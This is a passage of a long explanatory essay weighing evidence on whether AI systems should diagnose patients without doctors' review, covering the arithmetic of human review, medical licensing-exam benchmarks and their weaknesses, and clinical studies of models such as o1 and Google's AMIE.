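Most of the AI models are also out of date. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that Emanuel and colleagues dismiss an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But newer models have also replaced the ones in their own favourable studies. This double standard is partly reasonable, because if models keep improving, an old model's win probably still counts even though its loss may not. But that reasoning applies only to AI's own accuracy, since an experiment with an old model can't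 show how doctors would behave when checking a much better one.

### How a reviewer can add mistakes

A reviewer can spoil an AI system's right decisions as well as correct its wrong ones. As the AI improves, there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to spoil. This is the reasoning behind the third premise, which sounds odd because a second check ought to help.

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI diagnoses, corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct diagnoses.

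| AI's mistakes before review | Mistakes the doctor corrects | Mistakes the doctor adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The doctor is equally careful in every row, but review prevents 32 mistakes in the first row and adds 15 in the last. Review reduces mistakes only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the doctor changes to wrong ones. In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel gave the example of an AI system that is right 99.9% of the time. This doctor's review would raise its mistakes from one in 1,000 cases to about 20.

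The third premise does not always hold. If the doctor in the last row wrongly overrode only 0.2% of correct diagnoses, review would correct five mistakes and add two. A doctor who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its results by recognising the cases it gets wrong. The sum also counts every mistake equally. If the five corrected mistakes were missed heart attacks and the 20 added ones were unnecessary blood tests, most patients would want the review.

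So the premise depends on how doctors behave. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the experiments were medical, so most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in what appears to be the same review, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. A hospital whose doctors work without AI could therefore gain from AI with human review, even if it would gain more from AI alone.

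A commenter on Prasad's post about the essay argues that in most of these studies an expert has already assembled and checked the facts, so the doctor has nothing to correct. If that explains the results, they support the premise only for cases whose facts have already been checked. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one who checks whether the record is true. A wrong entry copied from note to note for ten years could mislead even an AI system that reasons perfectly.

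Some doctors who doubt per-case review worry that reviewers will accept the AI's mistakes, rather than wrongly override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where an AI tool flags likely cancer. Overriding the tool means extra documentation, and blame if the tool turns out to be right, so the doctor has a reason to give in. A reviewer who always gives in costs money and protects nobody, but doesn't make care worse than AI alone, because only wrong overrides can do that.

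The argument is also weak against sampled audits. Emanuel and colleagues object to people "in (or on) the loop" who correct the AI, but an auditor who studies last month's cases to measure the error rate doesn't change those decisions. Someone could accept all four premises and still want doctors to check a share of past cases indefinitely.

### Chess and self-driving cars

Emanuel and colleagues cite chess as a precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the computer alone was better than the best such teams. Chess is an unusually easy case because both sides see the whole board and the result is clear.

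Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, since they make decisions that can kill. Emanuel and Baker-Butler use it in a reply to Wachter, published in full in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They liken keeping doctors in the loop to rejecting driverless cars in favor of human-driven cars with automatic safety features. By their figure, those human-driven cars kill 70% more people than the robotaxi company Waymo's would, so Waymo's would kill about 41% fewer. A newspaper article quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* puts American road deaths at more than 39,000 in a year. If the figure held for all driving, driverless cars would prevent roughly 16,000 of them. Keeping a person in charge would then mean thousands of avoidable deaths, even if nobody could identify which deaths those were.

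The figure might not hold. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, says only that robotaxis "might be safer", and Waymo operates only in certain cities. A good record there may not carry over to other places, much as a good record with bladder infections may not carry over to other conditions.

The comparison also involves the wrong arrangement. A car's safety features step in while a person drives, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI diagnosis steps in after the machine has decided. The car figure may be a warning about doctors who use AI as an assistant, but it isn't evidence about whether letting a person veto a machine's decisions makes those decisions worse.

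Waymo has not removed people entirely, either. During a blackout in San Francisco, its cars sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that the requests came faster than staff could clear them, and cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights on. An autonomous medical service could face the same problem in a flu epidemic, when thousands of patients need a doctor at once. Waiting could be more dangerous for those patients than for passengers in a stopped car, who are usually safe, because a patient with sepsis gets sicker during the delay.

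Mistakes are also much easier to see on the road than in medicine. American regulators investigated Waymo after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and the company reportedly found a software fault, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Anyone nearby can see a car pass a school bus, but a similar fault that made an AI system miss early bowel cancer might go unnoticed for years.

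In *Deep Medicine*, Topol (2019) drew nearly the opposite lesson from self-driving cars. He thought cars might one day drive themselves without a human backup in ideal conditions, but that medicine as a whole would never do without doctors' oversight "across all conditions, all the time". The two positions are closer than they look, because Topol allowed that an algorithm might diagnose a skin lesion or an ear infection, and Emanuel and colleagues predict autonomy only in some workflows.

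### What the authors leave to doctors

Emanuel and colleagues limit their argument to cognitive work and accept that surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and other procedures still need human hands. They also make an exception for radiology. According to epocrates, they think people and AI work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists. They acknowledge recent studies in which doctors matched or outperformed AI, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and at handling cases with atypical features.

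Emanuel adds that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack shuts down the computers. This complicates his forecast, because doctors who seldom diagnose will get out of practice. A hospital would have to keep some doctors diagnosing patients unaided, or train them in simulations, even if AI did the job better on an ordinary day.

The AMA's John Whyte asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Vinod Khosla also expects emergency rooms to need doctors, according to TecnoAndroid, so the dispute is about cases like a bladder infection or a blood pressure check, where the patient can wait and doesn't need surgery.

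They also don't ask every clinic to switch now. Their follow-up essay, Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, accepts that doctors with AI tools may be a perfectly good way to provide care, and asks medicine to experiment with putting AI in control. Curai itself still has doctors supervising its AI assistants. A report covered in Axios' *Future of Health Care* forecasts a slower change, with people staying involved in clinical decisions for another five years and regulators approving AI for "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios" within a decade. Utah's acne trial is already testing one such scenario.

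### Replies about the evidence

Whyte's main objection is that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some do not support the thesis. Topol likewise commented that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel largely concedes the point about simulations. He told Southwick that only a few studies took place in real clinics, which he blamed on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Regulators want evidence from autonomous care before they permit it, but that evidence is hard to gather without permission. Supervised trials offer a way around this problem, and the lack of permission does not make simulations better evidence. Emanuel also replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it does not justify dropping review today.

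Wachter accepts more of the argument. He agrees that AI given a "curated set of facts" will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to pick out the essential facts of a messy case. As evidence of its current limits, he cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much worse when ordinary people described the case than when it received a written summary.

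Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the people in that study were describing someone else's illness, and that one of them described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache. They think a real patient would not have made that mistake. They also cite the 461 real patients in the table above, whose doctors recommended worse treatment than the AI did, even though the doctors had access to its advice. This is their best evidence against the objection about curated facts. It is weaker evidence against review, because the doctors wrote their own recommendations instead of approving or rejecting the AI's.

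Wachter mainly disagrees with the essay's conclusion. He thinks the essay is too optimistic about technology and, as his doorman comparison is meant to show, neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths, whereas doctors make many deadly mistakes. But a clinic can keep its doctors without having them approve every decision, and insulin dosing already works somewhat like this. According to Hindustan Times, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells patients how much insulin to take within targets and limits that a clinician has set.

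Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, also accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they still want clinicians to weigh each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes.

Ranji's warning about judging care by its steps applies here because many of the studies score medical histories, test choices and diagnoses rather than what happened to patients. Hospitals learned over decades that improving these scores did not always improve care. In a recent Kenyan trial, an LLM that advised clinicians improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as before. Emanuel could reply that the trial shows the weakness of combining clinicians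 with AI, since the clinicians still made the decisions. The result would fit equally well with good diagnoses that made no difference because patients could not get or take the right drug. Only a trial that also tested AI alone could distinguish these explanations.

### What would settle it

The argument for ending review depends on facts that researchers can measure, separately for each task:

- how often AI alone, doctors alone and doctors reviewing AI are wrong about comparable real patients
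- what share of the AI's mistakes reviewers correct, and what share of its correct decisions they spoil
- how much harm the corrected and the added mistakes would do
- whether patients live longer, recover faster or have fewer complications under each arrangement
- how these results change as models improve and doctors get less practice

Even doctors' own error rate is uncertain. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite 12 million misdiagnoses a year in the United States, while Newman-Toker's estimate implies about 75 million errors. Emanuel says that nobody knows the rate exactly. Reviewers' changes may be easier to measure, because programs like Utah's already record when doctors and AI disagree. To learn whether those changes help, someone would have to follow the patients and find out whether the doctor or the AI was right.

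## What passing a medical licensing exam shows

Following patients to find out whether the doctor or the AI was right takes months, but anyone can give an LLM a medical exam in an afternoon. Exam scores are therefore the best-known evidence that AI can diagnose. Many people ask why patients shouldn't trust an AI system as they would a doctor if it passes the same exam.

American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. According to the USMLE website, Step 1 covers the science behind health, disease and treatment. Step 2 CK (clinical knowledge) covers what a doctor needs to know to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what they need to treat patients without supervision, mainly outside hospital. Doctors generally take Step 3 after their first year of residency, the years of supervised work that follow medical school, according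 to the test-preparation company Achievable.

A doctor also needs a medical degree and enough time in residency before practising alone. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* points out that even a student with perfect scores on every licensing exam has to go through residency, because knowing medicine is different from having the judgement to practise it.

### From a pass to near-perfect scores

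Google's Med-PaLM, published in 2023, was among the first models to score above the passing threshold on USMLE-style questions (cited in *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks*). DeepSeek-R1-70B, an open model from early 2025, scored up to 97% on such questions, according to *OpenMedEval*. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four other models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam.

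In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues gave 1,273 USMLE-style questions to a range of current models (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 96.9% correct, or 40 mistakes. The best scores from 2025 were about the same, so these questions can no longer show much about whether models are improving.

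The 1,273 questions come from MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the exam. News reports that AI has passed the licensing exam usually refer to MedQA or something similar, not an official sitting of the exam. Each question in this test had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

### Why an exam works better for people

An exam can cover only a small part of medicine. It works because someone who answers 90% of a broad sample correctly has probably learned most of the rest too. In people, that knowledge also comes with other abilities. A student who knows the causes of fever and a stiff neck has usually spent years around patients, and can notice that a child is unusually drowsy or ask a parent about a rash.

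Medical schools also do most of the selection before the exam. Achievable reports that 97% of American and Canadian candidates passed Step 2 CK in 2024. These candidates had already completed most of medical school, and the exam screens out the few who haven't learned enough. During residency, senior doctors watch new ones examine patients, admit uncertainty and ask for help, which the exam doesn't test.

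An LLM has learned its medicine mainly from text, so a high score is much weaker evidence that it has these other abilities. It may have some of them, but someone has to test for them separately. An invented question in the style of the exam, about someone who has been tired for a month, shows what a score leaves out:

> A 45-year-old woman has been tired for a month. She has gained 4 kg, is constipated, and feels cold when other people do not. Her pulse is 54, her skin is dry, and her ankle reflexes are slow to relax. Which test is most likely to give the diagnosis?
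> (A) Haemoglobin (B) Thyroid-stimulating hormone (C) Colonoscopy (D) Depression questionnaire

The answer is B, because these are typical signs of an underactive thyroid. But most of the diagnostic work was done before the LLM saw the question. A real patient might say only, "I'm exhausted, I think it's work," and someone would have to ask about her weight and bowels, take her pulse and test her ankle reflexes. She may also mention a cough and a bad knee, which the question writer left out because they don't matter. The writer also included the right test among the four options and made clear that one of them is correct.

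In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of medical benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Doctors in the Swiss hospital study often failed to consider the correct diagnosis, a mistake that is hard to make when the question lists that diagnosis as a possible answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's 3% error rate therefore can't be compared with doctors' error rate in practice.

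LLMs also seem weaker at the earlier steps of diagnosis. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) summarises a study in which models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at drawing up a differential diagnosis. They tended to settle on a single answer too soon.

### Experiments that change the questions

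Researchers can test how much a model depends on the exam's format by changing the format without changing the medical content. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. For example, a doctor who decides that a patient needs a thyroid test, but doesn't see it listed, should pick "none".

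All six models scored 9 to 38 percentage points lower on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 93% to 84%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues conclude that AI should stay in a supporting role under human oversight until models can handle unfamiliar cases. But they didn't give the altered questions to doctors, who may also find them harder. A model could also have the medical knowledge and still avoid "none" because it is seldom the right answer in the exams it was trained on.

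Guo and colleagues did a similar experiment on 17 models, including GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Some of their questions came from difficult real cases published in JAMA. When they removed the right answer and offered "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time and a wrong answer the other half. When they offered "I don't know" instead, it chose that only 25% of the time, and when they offered "I need assistance", it chose that 20% of the time. This matters for any AI system that has to refer difficult cases to a doctor.

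These figures probably overstate the problem. The clinician who reviewed Bedi and colleagues' altered questions rejected 32 of 100, presumably because another option was still defensible. Guo and colleagues made their changes automatically and describe no such check. If a third of their questions had the same flaw, even a perfect model would choose "none" only about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 would still fall short of that, but by much less than it falls short of 100%.

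A model that rarely chooses "I don't know" may still be able to show its uncertainty through the probabilities it gives its answers. Freyer and colleagues tested "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give each option a probability. One model, JEV, gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and only 15 of those (1.7%) were wrong. Of its other 396 answers, 134 (34%) were wrong. A clinic could let such a system act on its high-probability answers and send the rest to a doctor. But it would have to test each model separately, because another model, Solar Decide Flash, got 13% of its answers wrong even when it gave them a probability of at least 90%.

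The largest of these experiments used Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. In some questions they replaced the right answer with "none", and in others they required the model to pick out every correct statement. The score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77% to 47%. Finding every correct statement is harder than choosing one option, so part of that drop is not evidence of weak reasoning.

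One small medical model, MediPhi, scored higher on the altered Polish questions. Lasik and colleagues found that this was because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct". A bias related to answer format can therefore raise or lower a model's score, and either change gives little evidence about its medical knowledge.

### Clues in the list of answers

Exam questions can also give away their answers. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on questions that combine a short case with a medical image. Most of the questions came from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The table shows how changes to the questions affected GPT-5.

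| Change to the questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, all NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, all JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image kept, same 175 questions | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a different option, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

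Without the image, nobody should be able to do better than guessing, which gives 20% with five options, but GPT-5 got 37.7% (third row). When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%, so the original wrong options must have been clues. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so if three of the five options are fungal infections, the answer is probably a fungal infection.

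The models were instructed to answer only with an option, so it was reasonable for them to guess, as a student would. But their success at guessing means that part of GPT-5's 66.3% came from something other than reading the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it mostly refused to answer, but refusing is by far the best response when a patient's scan is missing.

The last row is harder to interpret. A model that read the new image properly should have changed its answer, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. They also found that newer models did better than older ones even on the altered questions, so some of the progress is real.

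*Green Shielding* (2026) reports that removing the answer options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA but only 3.9% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of specialist questions. The order of the options can also matter. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling them changed 59.1% of a model's answers, and the model picked the first option much more often than that option was correct.

Models still had this weakness in tests published in 2026, but its severity varies a lot between them. In a study of bladder images, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% of the cases where none of the listed diagnoses fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o recognised between 9.5% and 27.3%. None of these altered-question experiments included GPT-6.1 Sol or other models from late 2026, so how much of the problem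 remains is unknown.

### Whether models have seen the questions before

MedQA has been public since 2021, so developers may have trained LLMs on it. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. A model that could solve 90% of the questions would score about 93% if it had also memorised the answers to a random third of them. Freyer and colleagues say they did not measure how much memorisation affected their results.

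However, leaked questions probably don't explain most of the high scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% of the questions correctly on the Japanese test, which took roughly half its questions from the 2019 national exam and half from the 2025 one. Even if the model had memorised the whole 2019 exam, it must have got about 94% of the 2025 questions right, and those had little time to spread online before Google released it that year.

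Lasik and colleagues looked for leaks directly, estimating that six models had seen between 3% and 27% of the questions in two Polish exams, depending on the model and the year. The estimates were about as high for the 2026 exams as for the 2015 ones, although the models had far less opportunity to see the newer questions. This suggests the method was partly detecting something other than leaks.

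The best remedy is to write new questions, because a developer can't train a model on questions that don't exist yet. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, MedEvalArena, that can generate new questions whenever researchers need them.

### How well exams predict what doctors do

AI's exam scores shouldn't be dismissed without considering how much the same exam can tell us about doctors. The best evidence comes from a Pennsylvania study, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), which linked the scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients hospitalized with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. About 2.7% of the patients died in hospital.

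Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of death, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for other differences. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who scores better than 84% of colleagues. At the study's death rate, 6% lower odds means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.9. The difference is small for any one patient, but it would add up to about 240 deaths across everyone in the study.

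The study can't show that knowing more medicine caused the difference. Most of the researchers also work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of a patient dying than American graduates with the same scores, a bigger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation in exam score.

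Scores predict other exam results more strongly. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* lists a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who scored one standard deviation higher on Step 2 CK scored, on average, 0.59 standard deviations higher on a test near the end of training.

So the exam is an imperfect guide to how well doctors perform too. But every doctor in the Pennsylvania study had passed it and trained under supervision. The study measures what a higher score adds to that training, so it gives no information about how an AI system that passed the exam without such training would do.

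Answering 97% of licensing exam questions correctly is strong evidence that AI can reason from a list of findings to a diagnosis. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that these exams isolate a kind of complex reasoning that people used to think only human experts could do.

### Tests that try to measure more

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to write the next reply in each rather than pick from multiple-choice answers. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for a good reply, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and another AI model checks whether the reply meets them. This is closer to how people use LLMs, and a model can lose marks for not asking for a missing fact.

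Marking written answers is difficult. Lasik and colleagues had doctors and an AI model mark the same 743 written answers to Polish exam questions. The doctors accepted 30% of the answers and the AI accepted 36%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the AI and the doctors was 0.65. Agreement among the doctors on a set of shared answers was 0.92, after the researchers excluded one doctor whose marks didn't fit. HealthBench's specific criteria should be easier to mark than a whole answer, but an AI marker can still be too generous in the same way. HealthBench also doesn't measure what the patient does after reading the reply.

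Other tests use real clinical data. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one of these, BRIDGE, which tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks ranged from deciding how urgently patients need care to billing. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday medical paperwork.

Simulated consultations, in which an actor plays the patient, test whether an AI system can draw out the facts that an exam question supplies. The licensing exam included one until 2021, according to AMBOSS's *The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)*. Its removal matters less for human doctors than for AI systems, because medical schools and hospitals also observe doctors with patients. A simulated consultation may be the first check of whether an AI system asks the right questions, though an actor working from a script is still easier to interview than a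 frightened or forgetful patient.

### What a pass should count for

An AI system that fails the exam shouldn't diagnose anyone unsupervised. Passing is a good reason to let a system begin supervised work, and the licensing scheme of Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would use the exam this way. But the leading models now score so highly that an exam requirement would exclude few of them, so nearly all the screening would have to happen during the supervised period.

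Regulators could make the exam more useful by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Some questions should have no correct option, and others should leave out a fact the model needs, so that the right response is to ask for it or hand the case to a doctor. Regulators should score those responses separately, because a system could do well overall and still never hand over a case.

Exams are also a cheap way to recheck a system whenever its developer changes the underlying model. The least expensive LLM in Freyer and colleagues' test cost about five cents per 1,000 questions. If an update reduced accuracy from 97% to 94%, a question set the size of MedQA would reveal about 38 more mistakes within hours, long before doctors noticed a pattern among their patients.

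However, a score across all of medicine is weak evidence of how well the AI handles any one condition. If it correctly answers all five of an exam's questions about bladder infections, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 45%. It would have to answer about 300 without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%, and even then someone else would have chosen which facts to include in each question.

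## How well AI diagnoses real patients

Diagnosing a patient in a clinic involves more than answering an exam question, because someone has to get the facts that the question would supply and then decide what to do. Studies differ in how much of this work they give to the AI. It looks best in studies where it only reads notes that hospital staff have written. In others, it interviews the patient or its advice affects what happens next.

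### Diagnosing from hospital notes

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, on the records of 79 patients chosen at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors marked the lists, usually without being able to tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

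| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After an emergency doctor had seen the patient | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The final version appeared in Science on April 30, 2026, with slightly different figures. QOSHE's *AI in the emergency department* (2026) reports that the AI scored 67% when patients arrived, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. Medical Brief reproduces the published title, which no longer includes the word "superhuman".

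The AI's lead was largest on arrival, when staff know least about a patient. At that point, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor, but only three more by admission. These differences are small, and the two doctors differed from each other by five to eight patients. A comparison with two doctors can't show how o1 would rank among emergency doctors in general.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Smithsonian magazine. This improves on exam questions, because no question writer had removed the irrelevant details. But a nurse had already talked to the patient and decided what to write down. A nurse who writes "chest pain, pale and sweating" has done part of the diagnosis. The two doctors also worked without seeing the patient, so they lost one of their main advantages.

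The hospital had already treated these patients, so nobody acted on the AI's answers. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often need to decide who to treat first and where to send each patient more than they need to name the disease. A critic quoted by Medical Brief said the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

### Interviewing the patient

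Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gathers the facts itself by questioning patients in a text chat. In earlier tests with actors, it diagnosed better than primary care doctors, but those doctors also had to work by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real patients at a primary care clinic belonging to the same Boston hospital. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

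Between April and November 2025, adults with an urgent appointment at the clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked what was wrong, asked follow-up questions based on the possible causes, and gave the patient a summary to correct. It then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript before the appointment.

Another doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if someone was in danger, if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop, or if the conversation might lead to clinical harm. Afterwards, this doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

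A hundred patients finished a chat with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, and supervisors didn't stop any of the chats. They added something three times: to check for an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have; to explain when to seek emergency care; and to correct AMIE for saying a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

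Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98. Eight weeks later, a panel of three doctors read each patient's chart and agreed on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven conditions in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and at the top in 55 (56%). The 90% is the relevant figure for a doctor who wants ideas, but the 56% would matter more for an AI system that issued official diagnoses, because it would usually have to choose one. The researchers didn't score the clinic's doctors in this way, so we can't tell from the study whether 56% is good or bad.

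Reviewers also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the doctors, without knowing whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cheaper. AMIE couldn't examine patients or read their medical records, so it could rule out fewer conditions and probably proposed more tests as a result.

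However, AMIE's results were not independent of the doctors' results. The doctors had received AMIE's transcript, and they reported reading it in 44 of the 60 surveys they filled in. Reading it may have improved some of their diagnoses. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have seen AMIE's list. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, although the difference could be due to chance.

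### Who was left out of the AMIE study

Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency. The study also excluded children, pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made over half of all urgent visits.

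Two more patients had to drop out mid-chat. The clinic had booked them for something else, but one wanted to talk about a pregnancy-related problem and the other about their mental health. Without a supervisor, AMIE would have to notice such patients and hand them over itself.

The study had no comparison group of patients who went straight to the doctor, so it can't show whether the chat made anyone's care better or worse. It was also much too small to rule out rare harm. When no serious event occurs in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a serious event. Even then, the result would apply only to similar patients with a doctor watching.

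The study also found that AMIE became more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not it was right, and that its confident diagnoses were no more accurate than its hesitant ones. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the AI to hand over cases when it is unsure. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors' confidence is just as poor a guide to accuracy. Some systems do hold back, however. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of simple complaints in virtual urgent care in which the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases.

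AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on a smaller, faster version. Google has since released stronger models, which might put the right diagnosis first more often. It would still take a larger study to show that they rarely harm patients.

### People using ordinary chatbots

AMIE was built to interview patients, but most people who ask an AI about their symptoms use a general chatbot and have to decide for themselves what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 British adults.

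Each participant read a description of an illness, written as if they had it. They named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly gave them one of three LLMs to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would. Most people in this control group used a search engine or a health website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

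The LLMs named conditions very accurately when the researchers gave them the full description, but they lost most of that accuracy when a person relayed the description instead.

| | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| LLM given the full description | 95% on average |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's own answer after the conversation | Under 35% |

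The first drop happened because participants did not give the LLM all the facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out necessary information. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the LLM told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

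The second drop happened because participants often didn't recognise the right answer when they saw it. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used an LLM. All the groups did about equally badly at choosing the right level of care, with around 43% of answers correct. Even with the full description, the LLMs chose correctly only 56% of the time.

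### Whether acting out an illness explains the result

Emanuel and Baker-Butler fairly object that these participants were describing somebody else's illness. Participants couldn't answer questions about symptoms that the description didn't mention, and they had little reason to persist for £2.25. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of being ill.

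But the control group was acting out an illness too. Acting may explain why everyone scored low, but it doesn't easily explain why LLM users scored lower than the control group. Participants also had an advantage over real patients because they were given a written description of the relevant symptoms. A man with a painful calf has no such description and may not think to mention last week's long flight.

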